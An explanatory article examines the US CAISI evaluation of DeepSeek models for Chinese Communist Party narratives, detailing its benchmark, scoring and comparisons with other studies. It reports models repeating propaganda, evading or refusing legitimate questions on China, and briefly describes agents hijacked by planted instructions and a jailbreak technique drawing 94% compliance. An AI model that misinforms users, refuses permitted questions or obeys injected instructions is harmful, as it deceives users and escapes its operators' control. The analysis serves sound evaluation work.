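# The 2025 CAISI evaluation of Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek models

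## Why the US government tested DeepSeek for political narratives

On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that the models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as American models.

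CAISI tested DeepSeek's models for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives because the White House had asked it to. A CCP narrative here is a claim or framing that the party promotes and that CAISI classed as inaccurate or misleading. Such testing is unusual for NIST, which mainly works on measurement standards. NIST announced the results ten weeks after the request in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which gives the finding on CCP narratives one sentence.

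### CAISI and its instructions

The Biden administration founded CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The institute tested advanced models under voluntary agreements with the companies that built them, and wrote guidance on the models' risks. Like NIST as a whole, it had no power to regulate.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. The heading of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick wanted the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*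 (2025). He also gave it the more political job of investigating "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems".

A more specific instruction followed on 23 July 2025 in America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI policy programme. The White House directed CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of China's frontier (most advanced) models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The quotations come from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the plan.

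That phrase covers two behaviours that readers of the results need to distinguish. A model may answer a question with an official talking point, or it may decline to answer, which researchers call a refusal. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing.

The instruction appears in the plan's section on free speech and "American values". In the same section, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It also wanted federal agencies to buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias". *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the test of Chinese models as a related effort and connects it with those models' growing popularity. CSET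 also notes that the framework never specifically mentioned misinformation. NIST was thus told to take misinformation out of its general guidance while its AI centre had orders that led it to count misleading claims in the output of Chinese models.

In a separate passage on national security, the White House gave CAISI the broader assignment of looking for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors (hidden triggers for malicious behaviour). CAISI was also to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. Most of the September report covers this broader assignment. The narrative test addresses the line about talking points, although NIST left that phrase out when it cited the plan in its announcement and mentioned only evaluating frontier models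 from China.

The centre published the DeepSeek evaluation under the name CAISI, but has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official documents. The order defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By November 2026 the centre's web page was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The remit on that page still includes adversaries' systems and malign foreign influence.

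### The seven models

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company founded in 2023 by Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a "reasoning" model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 came close to the best American systems of the time on mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download it for free. CAISI tested R1, its 28 May update R1-0528, and the later V3.1. Some accounts add V3, an earlier model, but NIST's announcement does not list it.

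For comparison CAISI used four American models, which it called the US reference models.

| Model | Developer | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Open |
| R1-0528 | DeepSeek | May 2025 | Open |
| V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | Open |
| Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | Closed |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | Open |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Closed |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | August 2025 | Closed |

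Four of the seven models came out in August 2025, after the White House issued its instruction, so CAISI had less than two months to test them and publish. All seven are old by late 2026 standards. CAISI has since evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST described as the most capable Chinese model up to that point, against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6.

The last column of the table matters a good deal for the political question. A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer can no longer control it or see what people ask. Users of a closed model such as GPT-5 send their questions to servers run by the developer or its cloud partners.

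In the Action Plan, the White House argued that open-weight models help startups, academics and organisations that cannot send sensitive data to an outside company, and that they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It therefore wanted the United States to have "leading open models founded on American values". The same reasoning makes a popular Chinese open model a concern. If the standard model in some field comes from Hangzhou, its developers there have shaped how it answers questions, and a government office has to test the model to find out how.

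### What Chinese law asks of a model

Chinese developers work under content rules that have no American equivalent. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids them to generate content that incites subversion of state power, harms the national image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The TechCrunch report *DeepSeek's updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds* describes the last of these as content that "damages the unity of the country and social harmony", and notes that the phrase could be read to include anything that counters the government's historical and political narratives. According to *Controlling information in the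 age of AI*, by Reporters Without Borders, even China's largest technology companies must keep their algorithms in line with official propaganda and censorship.

American politicians had concluded that DeepSeek was spreading propaganda well before CAISI tested its models. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote that DeepSeek "covertly manipulates the results it presents to align with CCP propaganda", and that Chinese law requires it to do so.

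The committee's version is somewhat stronger than the Interim Measures themselves. Article 4 prohibits kinds of content and names values in general terms, but it does not list claims that a company's model must repeat. A developer could comply by training a model either to refuse every question about a topic such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or to answer in the government's own words. The law explains why a Chinese model would avoid certain statements, but only testing can show how far a given model also argues the party's case, because that depends on what the developer did.

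The Measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. An American company that downloads V3.1 and runs it in Ohio is not providing such a service. But DeepSeek does, through its app and website, and it publishes weights for the models behind that service. Whether the Chinese rules have any effect in Ohio therefore depends on how DeepSeek complied with them.

### A filter on the app, or a habit in the weights

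According to *DeepSeek's updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds*, Chinese startups commonly comply by filtering prompts or fine-tuning the model.

A filter is separate software that the company runs around the model. It scans the user's message for sensitive names and phrases and, if it finds one, returns a stock message without passing the question to the model. A company can apply a similar check to the output, so the user may see an answer begin to appear and then vanish. The model itself may be able to give a full and accurate answer, and someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filter.

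Fine-tuning changes the model itself. After the main stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. If those examples pair questions about Taiwan or Xinjiang with officially acceptable answers, training shifts the weights until the model tends to give such answers without being told to, even to questions the examples don't cover. A slant can also enter during the main stage, without any decision by the developer, because much of the Chinese-language text available for training has already passed through state censorship. In both cases the slant is in the weights, so copies of the model have it too.

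In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the CCP concluded that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. The committees had requested documents from companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the Cursor coding tool. The chairmen compared the models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks, and argued that models are a harder problem. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product. The model keeps the original's training and behaviour, but the product's users may never learn where it came from.

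The chairmen are right about the mechanism, but open weights also let a user train the behaviour out. Perplexity, an American search company, did this with R1 in February 2025. It trained the model further on questions that the original had not answered directly, and released the result as R1 1776. But few companies that want a cheap model for customer service will make that effort, and they would first need to know that the model had the behaviour.

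American businesses that download DeepSeek's models get the weights without the app's filter, so assessing what they are taking on requires testing the weights alone. A test through the app would mix the filter's censorship with the model's own, and might well make the downloadable model look more censored than it is.

### The other findings

The narrative test was a short part of a long report, which Mireles (2025), in *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek*, put at 69 pages. NIST's follow-up on another Chinese model, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, cites Section 7 of the DeepSeek report for the test's method.

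The full report used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies, and mainly found that DeepSeek trailed. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. In the scores that NIST listed in the follow-up, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified and V3.1 solved 54.8%, but they were about a point apart on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5-mini, matched V3.1's performance and cost 35% less on average. The largest differences were in security. CAISI set the models up as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, and planted malicious instructions to divert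 them. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running on American frontier models. With a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had still risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, although that count starts from the month in which R1 came out, when the company had few users abroad.

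Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance. That leaves six at most for hijacking, jailbreaking and political narratives together.

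## How the narrative benchmark was built and scored

CAISI tested the models' political narratives with a benchmark it named CCP-Narrative-Bench. It asked each model open questions about China and checked the answers against a list of party claims. Each model received a percentage called the CCP alignment score, whose meaning depends heavily on which claims were on the list.

### The questions

CAISI used 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. In a free-response question, the model writes its own answer instead of picking from a fixed set. This is close to how people use a chatbot, and it can reveal a slant in what the model brings up unprompted, but somebody has to read and judge every answer.

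Testing in Chinese as well as English matters because an English-only test can miss refusals and steered answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of how models handle politically sensitive prompts, found that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese.

The benchmark's 190 questions are a respectable number. In the same study, several models seemed to treat CCP-sensitive questions differently when the researchers used eight prompts, but the difference disappeared with 32. For one version of DeepSeek V3, it fell from 75 percentage points to minus 3. A set as large as the benchmark's protects much better against such flukes, although a breakdown by topic would leave few questions in each group.

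Other studies have used far more prompts, with different aims. *R1dacted* (2025) used 10,030, selected because they tended to trigger censorship in R1, so they are little help in estimating how often ordinary questions would. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked R1 to comment on 646 sensitive topics, each as a "social issue in China", and used baseline prompts without the reference to China to separate caution about China from caution about social issues in general. CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, which shows whether they differ but not whether a given model treats China differently from other countries.

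NIST did not say who wrote the questions, only that CAISI had built the private benchmarks in its evaluation with academic institutions and other federal agencies. In its announcement, NIST did not name these partners or say which of them, if any, worked on the narrative test.

### Narrative flags

A narrative flag is a listed CCP narrative that the grader looks for in the answer to a particular question. For example, two invented flags for the question "Does Taiwan exist as a sovereign nation?" (from a different test, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, 2026) are "Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times" and "the United Nations recognised Taiwan as part of China in 1971". An answer that asserts only the second claim matches one of the two flags.

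Putting a claim on such a list requires judging that the party promotes it and that it is inaccurate or misleading. Official statements can usually confirm the first, but the second can be much harder to establish. The UN claim is easy to check because the 1971 resolution gave China's seat to the People's Republic and did not mention Taiwan. "Since ancient times" is vaguer. A grader who marks it as misleading is judging what readers will take it to mean, and historians might word the objection differently.

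The seriousness of the finding depends on the second judgement, because some party talking points are true. Chinese officials often mention that hundreds of millions of people have escaped poverty since the late 1970s, and a model that mentions it too is giving correct information. In September 2025 NIST wrote of "inaccurate and misleading" narratives, but when it defined the score that December, it referred only to "CCP talking points". If all the flagged claims are false or misleading, a high score means that a model misinforms people, but if some are true, part of the score only measures agreement with Beijing.

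Two later tests avoided this judgement. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far a model's answers deviated from those of other models. That method doesn't require anyone to decide what is true, but it makes the other models the standard. Most of them were Western, and the paper acknowledges that Asian ones might have given different results. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, counted any agreement with official positions, favourable description of the government or support for its authority as a pro-China lean. CAISI's standard is narrower than either, and I expect readers to care more about a model that fails it, provided that the flags are sound.

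### Running the models

Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights rather than through the developers' own services. This cannot be true of all seven models, because the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 are not public. CAISI must have reached those three through an API, which lets software send questions to a model on someone else's servers.

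CAISI used that arrangement again to evaluate another Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Staff downloaded the Chinese models' weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, but queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through APIs. They used the developer's recommended settings for GLM-5.2 and reproduced two of its published scores to rule out configuration errors. They warned that the Chinese companies' APIs might give different results.

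CAISI ran the model weights itself, which kept blocking by DeepSeek's API out of its results. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports that when prompts were sent through the API in February and March 2025, it sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* compared R1 with a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service, AWS, on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics. R1's answers deviated from those of the other models in all ten categories, but the AWS copy's did not. If Amazon was serving the same weights, something outside them, such as a filter or hidden instructions, caused the difference. However, *R1dacted* tested V3 through Microsoft's cloud and still found censorship, though at a lower rate than in R1. A business that rents DeepSeek from a cloud company may therefore see different behaviour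 from what CAISI measured.

### Grading the answers

If all seven models answered every question once in each language, CAISI had 2,660 answers to grade. NIST's web pages on the 2025 narrative test do not identify who or what graded them. Researchers often use another language model for grading. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus for its 30-question test, and CAISI used model graders in July 2026 to decide whether GLM-5.2 had complied with dangerous requests.

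A grader has to distinguish repeating a claim from reporting that someone else makes it. "Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times" matches the invented flag above. "Beijing maintains that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times, which many historians dispute" should not match, although it contains nearly the same words. A careless grader would count it as a match and penalise the more informative answer.

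Small grading errors also matter when scores are low, as most were in this test. If a grader wrongly ticked two flags in every hundred, a model that never repeated a party claim would score 2%. An American grader model might also share the American reference models' view of what counts as a neutral answer. The usual safeguard is to have people grade a sample and check how often they agree with the grader model. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, people reviewed all 128 Chinese-language answers from four models, a small enough set to check in full.

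### The CCP alignment score

NIST defined the score as the "average percentage of CCP talking points that the model aligns with" in its answers to the dataset's questions. Suppose there are n questions. Call the number of flags on the first question f₁ and the number that the answer matches m₁, and so on. The definition then reads most naturally as:

score = 100% × (m₁/f₁ + m₂/f₂ + … + mₙ/fₙ) / n

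Here is an invented example with three questions.

| Question | Flags | Matches | Percentage matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The average of the last column is 25%. Pooling all the flags instead gives 2 matches out of 11, or 18%. NIST's wording fits the first method better, since pooling produces a single percentage and leaves nothing to average, but it is too loose to rule out pooling.

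The choice affects how much each flag counts. When the scorer averages by question, the match on question 3 adds almost 17 points because that question has only two flags, while a match on question 2 would have added less than 7. With pooling, every match adds 9 points.

Press accounts made the unit even less clear. Ticong described the scores as shares of responses that aligned with party talking points, and Axios wrote of inaccurate and misleading "responses" where NIST had written "narratives". In the invented example, two of the three responses contain a match, so the share of responses is 67%. A reader who takes an alignment score of 25% to mean that a quarter of the answers contain propaganda could be far off, and in this example would underestimate the share.

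CAISI's score also cannot fall below zero, so it doesn't measure bias against China, as Ozerov's scale from −1 to +1 does. A model that invented atrocities and blamed them on Beijing would score 0%, the same as a model that answered accurately. An answer about 1989 that left out the deaths but repeated no official phrase might also score 0%. Longer answers have more room to match a flag, so some of the difference between two models could come from how much they write.

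### When a model refuses

A model that declined all 190 questions would score 0% by the formula above because it would repeat no narratives, even though it would be useless for learning about China.

NIST labelled its December chart of alignment scores "CCP censorship evaluation results", with higher scores meaning "more censored". That label fits a model that answers with the official line, but it can be wrong for one that gives no answer.

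NIST's short definition has no rule for scoring refusals, and the choice of rule can change the result. Suppose the answer to question 2 in the example was a refusal. Counting it as zero matches keeps the score at 25%, while dropping the question raises the score to 37.5%, the average of the other two. The scorer could also leave the score alone and publish a refusal rate beside it, which gives readers the most information.

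This problem occurred in *Echoes of Power* (2025), which compared answers from an American and a Chinese model and gave higher scores to greater disagreement. It scored DeepSeek's refusals as zero, so a refusal on a sensitive topic was recorded as the lowest possible disagreement.

Refusals distort a narrative score more for some models than for others. *R1dacted* separated template answers full of praise for China from direct refusals, and found that most of V3's refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. In Chinese, R1 mostly answers, but *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found propaganda framing in 78% of its replies to 32 sensitive prompts. Those replies would have passed as normal answers if CAISI had counted only refusals, so it had good reason to look for narratives.

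Newer DeepSeek models may need a different test. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of requests based on factually grounded criticism of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Some of this noncompliance may be blocking by the company that hosts the model, which the researchers distinguish from refusals by the model. If DeepSeek trained a later model to refuse where R1 had repeated the official line, its score for alignment with Party narratives would fall even though its users would be no better informed.

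Some tests now record the different behaviours separately. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Between 17% and 41% of the answers were balanced. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. A narrative score would detect the repeated doctrine but could miss the refusals and changes of subject.

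### What outsiders can reproduce

Anyone with enough computing power can still run the four open-weight models, but OpenAI and Anthropic can change or withdraw GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.

An exact repeat would also need the September 2025 versions of the questions in both languages, the flags and the grading instructions, since CAISI had expanded the questions and flags by December. NIST described its 19 benchmarks as a mix of public and private, but did not specify in the announcement which the narrative test was.

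It is reasonable to keep a benchmark private, because developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without any real improvement. In July 2026, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written itself and knew to be uncontaminated, although GLM-5.2's developer had placed it above Opus 4.7. But secrecy is a bigger drawback in a political test, because a sceptic would want to check the claim that a narrative is misleading, while anyone can accept that a mathematics problem has a correct answer without seeing it.

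MeriTalk reported that CAISI called its results preliminary. Other researchers can write their own questions and flags and run them on the same weights. If DeepSeek's models again repeat more false party claims than gpt-oss, that supports the direction of CAISI's finding, but the size of the gap will depend on the new questions and flags.

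## What the scores show and where "four times" comes from

DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated few of the party claims on CAISI's list. It scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, Ticong reported, compared with 2 to 3% for the US reference models. The "four times" in NIST's announcement is a ratio between small percentages like these. For V3.1 alone, the ratio is about two in English and four to six in Chinese.

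### The published scores

NIST announced the ratio without any scores. Ticong gave figures for V3.1 and for the American models as a group, but not for R1 or R1-0528. The last row of the table is for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that CAISI tested in November 2025. That row is not comparable with the others because CAISI used a larger set of questions and flags.

| Model | Test published | English | Chinese |
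|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 5% | 12% |
| US reference models | September 2025 | 2–3% | 2–3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 (expanded) | 7% | about 26% |

The September figures are second-hand, but Ticong's other numbers are largely accurate. Ticong reports that V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74% on Cybench, a hacking test, and in December NIST published 40.0 and 73.5 for the same results. Ticong's descriptions are less precise. The article says downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by "more than 1,000%", where NIST wrote "nearly 1,000%", and it describes the 5% and 12% as shares of responses.

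That is probably the wrong unit, because NIST later defined the score by talking points per question and referred readers to the September report for the method. The 12% would then mean that V3.1's answers in Chinese matched, on average, 12% of the claims listed for each question. If every question had five listed claims, a model could score 12% by repeating one claim in 60% of its answers or all five in 12% of them.

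### Getting to four

V3.1's 5% in English is 1.7 to 2.5 times the American models' 2 to 3%, and its 12% in Chinese is four to six times. Ticong's wording leaves it unclear whether "2 to 3%" is the range across the four American models or 2% in one language and 3% in the other. If rounding means that the 12% could be anything from 11.5% to 12.5%, and the American range anything from 1.5% to 3.5%, the ratio in Chinese could be anywhere from 3.3 to 8.3.

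NIST did not say in its announcement which models and languages the "four times" figure covers. It referred to "DeepSeek models" and "U.S. reference models" in the plural and mentioned no language, so the most likely reading is that the figure is an average over all three DeepSeek models in both languages.

V3.1's scores fit that reading if the other two DeepSeek models scored somewhat higher. If the American average were 2.5%, four times that would be 10%. V3.1 averages 8.5% over the two languages, which would be 3.4 times the American figure. R1 and R1-0528 would then need to average 10.75% to bring the average for all three models up to 10%. That is quite plausible, because NIST later called R1-0528 "the most censored PRC model that CAISI has tested".

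But other calculations also give "four times". If the American models scored 3%, V3.1's score in Chinese is by itself exactly four times theirs. The difference matters to anyone choosing a model, because a company that runs V3.1 in English should expect about twice the American models' rate of party claims, whatever the average across models and languages was.

### A large ratio and a small gap

V3.1 scored two or three percentage points above the American models in English and nine or ten above in Chinese. The ratio sounds bigger than the gap because the American scores are close to zero. The ratio is also much less stable. If the American figure is 3% instead of 2%, the Chinese ratio drops from six to four, while the gap only shrinks from ten points to nine.

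The gap on Chinese Communist Party narratives is large only as a ratio, unlike the gap in CAISI's jailbreaking test, where R1-0528's compliance rate was nearly 12 times the American rate and 86 percentage points higher.

Still, the gap in points probably makes the finding look smaller than it is. To score 100%, a model would have to repeat every listed claim in every answer, which would be unlikely even for an official spokesman. On the expanded test in December, R1-0528, which NIST called the most censored model, scored only about 26% in Chinese. If realistic scores run from about 2% to somewhere in the twenties, a difference of nine or ten points covers a good part of the range.

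NIST gave no error margins in the announcement. CAISI's later assessments do have them: CAISI put V4 Pro at 43.8 ± 5.4 on a programming test, for example. A rough limit for the narrative scores is easy to work out. The average varies most from one set of questions to another if each answer matches either all of its flags or none. In that worst case the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of questions. With 190 questions in each language, the 95% margin is about twice the standard error:

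| Score | Largest 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | ± 2 points |
| 5% | ± 3 points |
| 12% | ± 5 points |

Even in this worst case, the gap in Chinese is too large to be explained by chance. The gap in English might not be, since the choice of questions could produce a difference of two or three points by chance. The true margins are probably smaller, because most answers would match some flags and miss others, and because every model answered the same questions. The calculation doesn't cover grading mistakes or disputes about which claims belong on the list, and these may well be the larger problem for a political test.

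### Kimi K2 Thinking and the assessments of 2026

Kimi K2 Thinking is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it in Spanish and Arabic as well as English and Chinese, and compared it with GPT-5, R1, R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. In Chinese, Kimi aligned with about 26% of the talking points, similar to R1-0528. It aligned with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

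Switching from English to Chinese raised Kimi's score nearly fourfold, about as much as the headline difference between DeepSeek's models and the American ones. This pattern doesn't fit well with a campaign to persuade foreigners, since most of them would read the answers in languages in which the model repeated few of the narratives. Fine-tuning to satisfy Chinese content rules could produce the pattern, and so could training on censored Chinese text, but CAISI's scores aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

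NIST warned against comparing scores across the two versions of the test, so Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 12% don't show that Kimi is twice as bad. The added questions and flags may be easier to match. Kimi can be compared with R1-0528, since both took the expanded test.

CAISI left the narrative test out of two assessments in 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May, covers cost and five areas of capability, from cybersecurity to mathematics, and has no narrative score. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 adds agent security and safeguards against misuse but has no section on censorship either. Neither document shows whether DeepSeek's V4 generation repeats party claims more or less than V3.1 did.

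Outside tests of that generation suggest that refusals have become a larger part of the problem. In *InfoOps Bench*, V4 Pro complied with requests critical of China 55 percentage points less often than with harmless ones, while ten of the 19 models showed a drop of less than ten points. Ozerov also found a high refusal rate on political topics in V4.1 Flash, but not in most other recent Chinese models, which tended to give the official position.

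### Chinese answers and English answers

Independent researchers have tested DeepSeek's models with different questions and units, so their percentages should not be expected to match CAISI's. They can still check whether the results follow the same pattern, and most of them find the same pattern across languages that CAISI did.

Huang, Lin and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They took 1,200 news stories from a Taiwanese database that tracks online trolls and had a model turn each story into a general question without names, places or dates. For instance, a story about layoffs at a particular factory would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. Both models answered each question in English, in the simplified characters of mainland China and in the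 traditional characters of Taiwan, for a total of 7,200 answers.

R1 produced propaganda more often than o3-mini-high. Its rate was highest in simplified Chinese, lower in traditional Chinese and close to zero in English. Propaganda also appeared in its answers about culture and lifestyle, where a reader would be less likely to look for it. CAISI asked directly about Chinese history and politics, so the same difference between languages appeared in two tests that used very different questions.

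The grading was fairly rough. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 3 on five features, including slogans and the handling of dissent, and an answer that scored at least 1 on any of them counted as propaganda. In a pilot, GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time. The questions were also written and translated by another OpenAI model, o3-mini, so the comparison with R1 could have been biased in favor of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. That is a weaker explanation for the differences among R1's own answers, though GPT-4o may have graded Chinese text more strictly than English.

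Ozerov found a similar effect in 2026 with newer models and hundreds of questions in five languages. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, but the differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Telling a model that a US company was using it generally made the answers less favourable to China, so the language of a question may affect the answer partly by indicating who is asking.

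If American models' scores also shift a little when they answer in Chinese, DeepSeek's Chinese score should be compared with their Chinese scores for the ratio to be fair. Comparing it with an American model's English score would treat a general effect of language as specific to DeepSeek.

Daily Security Review took CAISI's results in English and Chinese as a sign that the slant is part of the models' behaviour and not an artefact of one language. V3.1's scores support a weaker claim, that the model shows some slant when asked in English and more than twice as much when asked in Chinese.

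Territorial claims are the main exception. On a ten-point test about Taiwan's sovereignty in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1 scored 0 in both Chinese and English. Its written reasoning included the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times" and a reminder to convey the One China principle accurately. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that R1 and R1-0528 also gave Beijing's position in English on Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India administers and China claims. An average over 190 questions can hide this pattern, because a model might score 5% in English either by repeating a few claims across all subjects or by being accurate on most subjects and reliably wrong about borders.

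### R1, R1-0528 and V3.1

The fullest comparison of DeepSeek's versions comes from SpeechMap, a non-profit that tests which subjects models will discuss. It put 50 sensitive questions about China to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. An AI grader sorted the answers into complete, evasive and refused. China Media Project, which analysed the data, gave these shares of complete answers in Chinese:

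| Model | Release | Complete answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 52% |
| R1 | January 2025 | 30% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 2% |

With 50 questions, 2% is one answer. Most of the other answers were evasive, and many of those were official slogans, such as the statement that Tibet is "an inalienable part of China". In English, R1-0528 stayed relatively open and improved slightly on R1. The difference between languages extended beyond China. R1-0528 answered in detail when asked in English about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard, but in Chinese it replied that China does not comment on the internal affairs of the United States.

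SpeechMap and CAISI thus both found that R1-0528 was heavily censored in Chinese, although 2% complete answers and a 26% alignment score look very different. A reply made of slogans fails SpeechMap's test outright, while on CAISI's test it matches only the flags it repeats. R1-0528 hardly ever dealt properly with SpeechMap's questions, so the 26% does not imply that it dealt properly with the other three quarters of CAISI's material.

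China Media Project connects the tightening with DeepSeek's success. Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and attended a symposium with Xi Jinping in February, and by the end of that month 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's models for their services. This is a reasonable explanation for the change from R1 to R1-0528, but it explains V3.1 less well. DeepSeek was no less prominent when V3.1 came out in August, yet NIST's description of R1-0528 as the most censored model implies that V3.1 scored lower.

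V3.1 also treated CCP-sensitive prompts differently from comparison prompts in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, where it was one of four models with a moderate gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. The leading Western models all had gaps within 10 points of zero. The exact size of V3.1's gap is uncertain because the test used only 32 prompts, but its position between the Western models and the most heavily censored Chinese models agrees with CAISI's scores.

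R1 itself often left things out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested it in Chinese on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material censored in China. For 12 topics (1.9%), DeepSeek's API gave no answer, blocking four and returning a blank for eight. For another 72 (11.1%), R1 discussed the topic in its written reasoning but gave an answer containing none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China. Questions about the legal system, politics and history were affected most, while those about technology and the environment were not affected.

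The audit's 11.1% is close to V3.1's 12% in Chinese only by coincidence. The audit counted answers that left out the subject, so it would not have counted a reply that named the subject and then repeated the party's position.

The refusal rate also depends heavily on the choice of questions and models. R1 gave no answer to 1.9% of the topics in the audit. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study in which Chinese models refused 30 to 60% of 145 sensitive questions, compared with 0 to 3% for Western models. When the Chinese models answered, their responses were shorter and sometimes disputed the premise, omitted key information or invented facts.

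## How officials, analysts and critics received the finding

American officials used CAISI's report to argue against relying on DeepSeek, but they seldom mentioned the finding on CCP narratives. Analysts and critics discussed it more. Some treated the scores as proof that Chinese models spread party ideology, while others objected that CAISI had looked for only one government's bias.

### How Washington used the report

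Lutnick presented the evaluation as an American victory. In NIST's announcement he said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", which "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He did not mention Chinese Communist Party narratives. His conclusion about foreign AI is broader than the evidence, since DeepSeek was the only foreign company whose models CAISI had tested.

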